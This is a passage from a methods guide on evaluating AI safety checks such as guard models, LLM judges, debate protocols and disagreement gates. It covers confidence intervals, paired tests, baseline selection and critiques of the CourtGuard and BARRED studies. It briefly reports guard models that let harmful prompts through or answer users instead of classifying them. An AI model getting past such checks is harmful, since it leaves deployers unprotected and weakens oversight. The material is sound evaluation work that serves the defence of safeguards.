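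To test for overlap, a researcher could write new prompts that match the public test prompts in subject, style, difficulty and share of harmless cases, and label both sets under one policy. If a guard still did much worse on the new prompts, overlap would be a more likely explanation. Keeping test data private helps avoid the same problem with later guards. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that process images and text.

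New prompts don't solve every problem, because results on any fixed set of attacks may not hold against opponents who adapt to the check.

### What a few hundred cases can show

Suppose a check blocks 3 of 300 harmless test cases. The measured false positive rate is 1%, but another 300 cases might have given 0 or 6 false alarms. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The exact Clopper-Pearson method gives an interval of 0.2% to 2.9%. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, the check could therefore wrongly block about 20 to 280 of the 9,800 harmless ones.

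The usual textbook formula is unsuitable here. For a measured rate p in n cases, it gives

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

which is −0.1% to 2.1% in this example. A negative rate is impossible, and the upper limit is too low. With no false alarms at all, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the rate were known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that such intervals are often too narrow for small test sets. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is 0.3% to 2.9% here. They consider the exact method somewhat too cautious, but for this example the choice hardly matters.

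A study needs many harmless cases to show that a false positive rate is very low. Even with no false alarms, it needs 299 cases to say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to say that it is below 0.1%.

### Comparing two checks on the same cases

Overlapping intervals don't settle whether one check is better than another, because both checks ran on the same cases. A paired test uses this fact. Suppose checks A and B give these results on 200 harmful cases:

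| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | 140 | 22 |
| A misses | 12 | 26 |

A has 81% recall and B has 76%. The 166 cases on which they had the same result say nothing about which is better. If the checks were equally good, each of the other 34 cases would be equally likely to favour A or B, like a coin toss. The exact version of McNemar's test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 12 in either direction:

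p = 2 · Σ C(34, k) / 2³⁴, summed from k = 22 to 34, which is about 0.12

Two equally good checks would therefore differ by this much about one time in eight, which is more often than the usual cutoff of one in twenty. A test that treats the results as two unrelated samples would give a p-value of about 0.22, because it ignores which results belong to the same case.

The result doesn't show that the checks are equally good either. An approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from B being 0.7 points better to A being 10.7 points better. With four times as many cases and the same proportions, the p-value would be below 0.001. Researchers can use a power analysis to estimate in advance how many cases they need. They would need about 530 harmful cases for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points if the checks disagree on 17% of cases. Comparing the false positive rates requires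 a separate paired test on the harmless cases.

### Related cases, repeated runs and many comparisons

These calculations assume that each case is independent. Many test sets break this assumption, because their developers write several versions of one request or take several examples from one conversation. Suppose 1,000 prompts come from 50 templates with 20 versions each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.3. The formula given earlier for correlated votes gives an effective sample size of about three independent prompts per template, or about 150 for the whole set.

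Clustered resampling accounts for this. The researcher draws 50 templates at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, keeps all the versions of each template drawn, and calculates the difference between the checks. After repeating this thousands of times, the researcher takes the middle 95% of results as the interval. The method works poorly with few clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the standard formula with a correction for clusters gave intervals too narrow on small test sets, and they suggest a Bayesian model instead.

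Repeated runs measure a different kind of uncertainty. NAAIMES warns that a model's output can vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider groups requests. Five runs on 200 cases don't amount to 1,000 independent cases, so the analysis should keep the runs of each case together, like the versions of one template. The study should also report how many cases received different verdicts across runs, because an average can hide this instability. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* proposes a regression method that also estimates how difficult each test case is and how much of the variation comes from each source.

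Testing many pairs of checks makes a false discovery likely. Ten guards form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 90%. Young used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cutoff by the number of tests and so requires a p-value below 0.0011. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its cutoff. A study that compares one new check with nine baselines, and makes no other comparisons, has to correct for only nine tests.

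### When a judge supplies the labels

If a judge serves as the reference scorer, its mistakes add uncertainty that ordinary tests ignore. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives an example in which a judge with "substantial" agreement with people produced a highly significant difference that did not exist. Arawjo recommends correcting the judge's scores with a smaller set of human labels, a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form,

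corrected rate = judge's rate on all cases + average of (human label − judge's label) on the cases people labelled

Suppose a judge labels 14% of responses harmful with a baseline check and 10% with a new one. People then label 100 random responses from each. The judge flagged four more responses than people did in the baseline's sample, and the same number as people did in the new check's sample. Subtracting these differences gives a corrected rate of 10% for both checks, so the new check no longer has an advantage. The confidence interval must also account for the small number of human labels, so it will be wider than one based on the judge alone.

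### Fixing the analysis in advance

A researcher who tries several thresholds, category mappings and tests can usually find a combination that favours the new method. Preregistration prevents this by requiring researchers to record their choices before they see the results. For a comparison of safety checks, the record should include the main measure, the operating point, the category mapping, the number of cases and runs, the statistical test, and the treatment of missing outputs. Researchers can still explore the data afterwards if they label those results as exploratory.

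NAAIMES also recommends separate data for trial runs, tuning and the final result. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. Its guidance does not cover tests of safeguards, and a study with a strict false positive target may need a larger final set. With 1,000 harmless cases, for example, a 20% share would leave 200, too few to show that the false positive rate is below 1%.

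### Unreadable outputs and timeouts

A check sometimes returns no verdict because it takes too long or its output is unreadable. Researchers should always count these cases. Suppose a check catches 150 of 200 harmful cases, misses 30 and returns no verdict on 20. It also blocks 3 of 300 harmless cases and returns no verdict on another 12.

| If there is no verdict | Recall | False positive rate |
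|---|---|---|
| drop the case | 83% | 1% |
| let the request through | 75% | 1% |
| block the request | 85% | 5% |

Dropping the cases gives the check the lower false positive rate and nearly the higher recall, a combination no real system could achieve. The study should apply the rule the deployed system would use or, if that is unknown, report both of the other rows. Dropping cases with unreadable verdicts can also make the test easier, because these verdicts may be concentrated on contested cases, as they were in Shu's panel of judges.

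Young's study shows how much the handling of unreadable outputs can change a guard's measured recall. According to the text, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B let through 12.5% of harmful prompts, but in the main results it caught only 49.9%. The remaining 38% probably produced outputs without a readable verdict. Excluding them would raise the guard's measured recall to about 80%. In about 11% of its responses, the guard answered the user instead of classifying the prompt.

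The study should give every check the same time limit and number of retries, and include the retries in its cost figures. It should also report how many verdicts are missing for each check, separately for harmful and harmless cases.

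## Choosing the baselines for a given claim

A study can hold every condition equal, label its cases well and still run the wrong baselines. Nobody can run every method, so researchers need a rule for choosing:

Include a baseline if, without it, a reader could explain the reported gain by something simpler, cheaper or already available.

The reason for this rule is that a gain supports a method only if other explanations for it fail. Suppose a company reports that having three models debate each refund cut wrongful refunds by half. A sceptical reader can suggest at least four other explanations, and each calls for its own kind of baseline:

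- The debate may simply have stopped more refunds of every sort. A floor baseline, such as random blocking at the same rate, tests this.
- A written $100 limit might have stopped the same refunds. This calls for the simplest adequate method, meaning whatever a competent developer would try first.
- Three separate opinions might have worked as well without the debate. To find out, the researcher runs the proposed method with its distinctive part removed.
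- A guard model that anyone can download might have done better. The study therefore needs the strongest current alternative.

One baseline can fill two of these roles. If a study proposes a new prompt for a judge, the old prompt is both the simplest adequate method and the proposed method without its distinctive part.

The rule also excludes baselines that could not explain the gain. A study that claims only that one set of regular expressions runs faster than another doesn't need a debate baseline, because debate could not explain the difference in speed. When a reviewer names a missing method, the researcher can reasonably ask which explanation of the gain it would test, and leave it out if there is none. Because new guards appear often, researchers should also settle the list on a stated date, before they see any results.

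### From claim to baselines

Every study needs the floors. The table lists the other baselines for six kinds of proposal.

| New method | Simplest adequate method | Distinctive part removed | Strongest current alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | a small classifier trained on the same examples | the same backbone, trained without the new data or design | a guard with built-in categories and one that takes a written policy |
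| Validator | the permission rules already in place | the same rules without the new kind of rule | a judge that reads the same records |
| Judge | one call with a short prompt and the full policy | the same model and policy without the new rubric or procedure | a guard that takes a written policy |
| Abstention rule | an instruction that describes when to abstain | the same answers, withheld by a plain confidence threshold | the best other confidence score, at equal coverage |
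| Debate protocol | one call to the best debater | a vote over independent samples, and instances that revise alone | the best single judge or guard within the same budget |
| Disagreement gate | the confidence of one checker | a majority vote on the same verdicts | the best single judge or guard, escalating as many cases |

"Strongest" should mean strongest on development data for the task at hand. Published rankings conflict too much to settle the choice.

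Some proposals also need a baseline from another family. If any part of the policy can be written as an exact rule, the study needs a validator for that part. If the proposed method calls a model more than once per case, the study needs a voting baseline that makes the same number of calls. An abstention baseline makes sense only if the harm comes from wrong answers.

### A disagreement gate on 10,000 requests

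Return to the 10,000 requests, of which 200 are harmful. Three checkers built on different models read each request with the same policy. Each has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. The gate allows a request that no checker flags, blocks one that all three flag and sends the rest to a person. Suppose the verdicts fall out like this:

| Checkers that flag the request | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Gate's action |
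|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 8,950 | allow |
| one | 12 | 430 | escalate |
| two | 24 | 220 | escalate |
| three | 160 | 200 | block |

The gate escalates 686 requests to a person. If that person decides all of them correctly, the system misses 4 harmful requests and blocks 200 harmless ones. A majority vote on the same verdicts misses 16 and blocks 420. A paper that reported only these figures would unfairly favor the gate, because the vote had no human help.

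A full study would run these arms:

| Arm | Role | Calls per request | What it must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | floor | 0 | nothing |
| Majority vote plus random escalation | floor | 3 | cases escalated |
| Most accurate checker, escalating its least certain cases | simplest adequate method | 1 | cases escalated, harmless requests blocked |
| Majority vote alone | escalation removed | 3 | the same saved verdicts |
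| Most accurate checker run three times, scores averaged | variety of models removed | 3 | cases escalated, harmless requests blocked |
| Strongest current guard or judge, escalating its least certain cases | strongest alternative | as many as the gate's cost allows | cases escalated, harmless requests blocked, cost |
| The gate | proposed method | 3 | |

An arm that escalates by confidence blocks requests that score above an upper threshold, allows those that score below a lower one and escalates the rest. The researcher sets both thresholds on separate data so that the arm escalates about 686 requests and wrongly blocks about 200. The arm then differs from the gate mainly in how many harmful requests it misses.

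The same person should review the escalated cases from every arm in mixed order, without knowing which arm each case came from. A request that several arms escalate needs only one review. Random escalation needs no reviews if the researcher calculates its result from the reviewer's measured error rates.

The results permit different conclusions:

| The gate misses fewer harmful requests than... | ...but no fewer than... | Conclusion |
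|---|---|---|
| no check | the majority vote alone | Sending split cases to a person did not reduce missed harm. |
| the majority vote alone | random escalation | The person helped, but disagreement did not pick out the harmful requests that the vote missed. |
| random escalation | one checker's confidence | Disagreement finds missed harm, but one model's uncertainty finds as much with a third of the calls. |
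| one checker's confidence | one checker run three times | The extra calls help, but using different models does not. |
| one checker run three times | the strongest alternative | Different models add something, but a buyer has an option at least as good. |
| every other arm | | The gate is the best method tested for this traffic and this amount of human review. |

Two hundred harmful requests are few for testing a claim of "no fewer". If the gate missed 4 and another arm missed 9, even the most favourable pattern of paired results would give a p-value of 0.06. The study should add harmful cases and then weight the results back to the 2% base rate.

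An oracle, a selector with access to the right answers, can show how much room for improvement remains. Hu and colleagues used one in their study of when to call for a debate. In this example, the majority vote makes 436 mistakes. With 686 escalations, an oracle would find all of them, the gate finds 232, and random escalation would find about 30.

### CourtGuard

Published studies rarely include all four kinds of baseline, and what they leave out can change the conclusion. Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, propose a debate grounded in written policy. It works in four steps:

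1. Software finds the three policy passages most similar to the prompt and the response.
2. An attacker argues that the response is unsafe, and a defender replies. By default they do this twice.
3. A judge reads the debate and gives one score from 1 to 3 for breaches of the policy and another for practical danger.
4. The software adds the scores. A total of 2 or 3 means safe, 4 borderline, and 5 or 6 unsafe.

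The set of baselines is unusually broad, with nine guard models and four kinds of judge, each of which runs on both of CourtGuard's backbones. On average across eight test sets, CourtGuard with gpt-oss-20b came first, with 87% accuracy and an F1 of 0.86. WildGuard, which needs one call to a much smaller model, reached 86% accuracy and an F1 of 0.84.

The average gives a set of 50 cases as much weight as one of 445. Pooling all 1,785 cases gives a different picture:

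| Method | Calls per case | Accuracy, gpt-oss-20b | Accuracy, Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge that gives reasons, no policy text | 1 | 83.6% | 85.0% |
| Three judges combined, no policy text | 3 | 84.3% | 85.7% |
| CourtGuard, one round | 3 | 85.3% | 84.2% |
| CourtGuard, two rounds | 5 | 85.5% | 85.5% |

(The paper prints the figures for the three combined judges a second time under another baseline's name. The scores on the separate test sets show that they belong to the three judges.)

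When each method used three calls, CourtGuard classified 18 more cases correctly than the three judges on one backbone and 26 fewer on the other. CourtGuard's debate therefore had no consistent advantage over the judges' vote, even though CourtGuard also had the policy text.

These tests omit the most important baseline, which is a single call to the same backbone model with the same policy text. The paper's ablation, a test that removes one part of a method, takes away the policy and keeps the debate, so it can show what the policy contributes but not what the debate contributes. Even its estimate of the policy's contribution is imperfect, because the version without the policy is also changed to score only practical danger.

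Another comparison in the paper suggests that the policy text matters more than the debate. The full CourtGuard uses two policies, one from the industry group MLCommons and one from OpenAI, while the baseline gpt-oss-safeguard received only a version of the MLCommons policy. When CourtGuard also used only MLCommons, its accuracy on gpt-oss-20b fell from 85.5% to 81.0%, almost the same as gpt-oss-safeguard's 81.1%. With only that policy, CourtGuard caught more harm than gpt-oss-safeguard but also raised more false alarms. These results don't show how gpt-oss-safeguard would have done with both policies.

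Suleymanov and colleagues did include the missing baseline in a smaller test, which asked whether 100 Wikipedia edits were vandalism. All the methods were given Wikipedia's policy. The plain backbone scored 86%, while CourtGuard and a single call to gpt-oss-safeguard each scored 90%. The difference of four edits could easily be due to chance. The result supports the claim that CourtGuard can adapt to a new policy without training, but a single call to an existing guard adapted equally well.

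The study also leaves out trivial baselines, such as blocking everything. Its published scores imply that roughly nine in ten of the cases from the BeaverTails dataset were harmful, so blocking every case would have had an F1 of about 0.96 on that dataset. The best method tested, WildGuard, scored 0.88.

The paper also reports results on corrected labels, which favour CourtGuard. Auditors mainly reviewed cases where CourtGuard disagreed with the original label, and a label was changed only if three people all agreed with CourtGuard. With the corrected labels, accuracy rose by 5.2 points for the two-round version of CourtGuard on gpt-oss-20b and by 3.9 points for WildGuard. The auditors may have been right about every label they changed, but they were less likely to review wrong labels that CourtGuard agreed with. Reviewing a random sample of cases would avoid this bias.

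### BARRED

Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, use debate differently, to check training data. Their method turns a written policy into a small guard model. A language model writes examples close to the boundary between allowed and forbidden, each with an intended label. An advocate defends the label before two judges, who have up to two rounds to agree with it. If they don't, the language model revises the example and tries again. The debate happens before deployment, so it adds nothing to the guard's running time.

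Mazza and Levi, who work at the company Plurai, generated 1,000 examples for each of four tasks. The table gives accuracy on the test cases that did not come from their generator:

| Check | Repeated messages | Employee locations | Research plans | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, prompted | 52% | 70% | 52% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, trained with BARRED | 96% | 87% | 93% | 89% |
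| GPT-5 mini, prompted | 94% | 87% | 92% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 90% | 82% | 80% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 89% | 77% | 87% | 75% |

Two of these baselines are particularly well chosen. The prompted GPT-4.1 nano is the trained model's backbone without the training, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the training data. GPT-5 mini wrote and judged that data, so a reader would ask why a developer shouldn't just use it instead. The trained model roughly matches GPT-5 mini on three tasks and clearly beats it on health advice. This is good evidence that a small trained guard can replace a larger prompted model on tasks like these, but weaker evidence that the trained models consistently do better, since their lead over GPT-5 mini is about three cases on repeated messages and two on plans.

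The study also claims that debate is critical to the quality of the labels. In its ablation, accuracy fell from 85% to 58% when the researchers trained on unchecked examples, and to 53% when one model criticised and revised its own examples. But training on unchecked examples removes the judges, the revisions and the debate all at once. The study lacks a baseline in which two judges read each example once, without an advocate or a second round, and the revision process stays the same. In the task that Mazza and Levi analysed in detail, more than 30% of debates involved some disagreement or a rejected label. The two judges accepted the rest immediately, so this simpler filter might well have kept most of the same examples.

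The study also left out DynaGuard, a guard trained to follow written policies, even though the first two tasks come from DynaGuard's benchmark. It had no validator either. One policy forbids revealing the GPS coordinates of individual employees, and a pattern that matches coordinates is an obvious thing to try. The pattern might fail, for instance by blocking the coordinates of an office, but without that test readers can't tell how much of the task needs a model.

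### Other baseline sets

In the study of companion chatbots by Liao and colleagues, the baselines received the policy in different ways. The judges and gpt-oss-safeguard received the same policy prompt, and Llama Guard 3 received the study's 13 categories in the part of its format meant for them. Qwen3Guard used its standard format with a fixed policy template, so its low score is weak evidence about its design.

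Semantic Quorum Assurance doesn't compare its panel of reviewers with a plain vote by the same reviewers, and this omission affects its main claim. He and Yu distinguish their system from self-consistency and debate because its reviewers don't keep talking until an answer emerges. But that difference doesn't necessarily make the system more accurate, and their figures can't show that it does without the plain vote as a baseline.

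A brief search of preprints in October 2026 found no study that runs all seven families under shared conditions, though one may exist. CourtGuard comes fairly close, with guard models, judges, voting and debate, but it has no validator, abstention rule or disagreement gate as a baseline. Without such a study, nobody can combine the results of separate papers into an overall ranking of the families. This matters less for a single proposal, which seldom needs all seven.

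### What official guidance asks for

Most official guidance on this subject is advisory, and it addresses whether a safeguard is good enough rather than whether it is better than another.

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, recommends five steps to developers of the most capable models:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, ideally including which attackers they should stop.
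2. List the safeguards in the planned system.
3. Gather evidence that they work, for example from attacks by expert testers or from existing datasets, and involve outside organisations.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new attacks appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

None of these steps specifies a comparison baseline. Developers need to compare a check with baselines as well as test it against its requirement, because a check can beat every baseline and still let through too much harm, or meet its requirement and be no better than a cheaper method. The third step does suggest testing safeguards individually as well as together, which could also help show what each one adds. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* goes further and works through an example safety case, a structured argument that a system's safeguards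 are adequate.

NIST released a draft on benchmark tests in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and cover three stages: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every objective. The guidance from NAAIMES (2026) does not cover safeguards, not even automated tests of refusal. It also leaves out the evaluation of agents, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them.

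The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing. Providers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply. Article 55 covers the model and its risks but doesn't require a comparison between safety checks, so a researcher who publishes a new check can't take a list of baselines from it or from the UK and US guidance.

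### When the full set costs too much

A small research group may not be able to afford all these arms. Each version of a trained guard needs its own training run, providers charge for every call to a hosted model, and a live agent has to repeat whole tasks under every check.

Still, the most informative baselines often take the least compute. The floors need only arithmetic, apart from the unguarded run, and removing part of a method usually reduces the compute it needs. Two-round CourtGuard needs up to 8,925 model calls for its 1,785 test cases, while the missing arm would have needed 1,785. BARRED's missing filter would have used fewer calls per example than the debate.

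Reusing saved verdicts reduces the cost further. In the design for the disagreement gate, the same 30,000 calls cover the gate, both versions of the vote and the single checker. Running that checker twice more takes another 20,000 calls, and an alternative that needs one call per request takes 10,000. At the rates worked out earlier for Na's two guards, these 60,000 verdicts would cost between about $1 and $170. Human review would probably cost more, because four arms that each escalate 686 requests need up to 2,744 reviews, or about 46 hours at a minute each.

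If the full set is still too much to run, the minimum is the floors and the proposed method without its distinctive part, on the same backbone and at the same operating point as the full method. This comparison supports a claim such as "adding this part to this system reduced missed harm from 10% to 6% on these cases, at the same false positive rate". It doesn't support a claim that the method is the best available, or that a simpler one would do worse.

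A study of the disagreement gate should at least include the majority vote and random escalation as baselines. If the researcher has saved the single checker's confidence scores, adding that baseline requires only the additional reviews, so there is little reason to omit it. These comparisons could support the claim that disagreement among these three checkers is a better guide to which requests need review than chance or one checker's own uncertainty. A group with money for one more arm should add the strongest current alternative if it wants people to use the gate, or one checker run three times if it wants to explain why the gate works.
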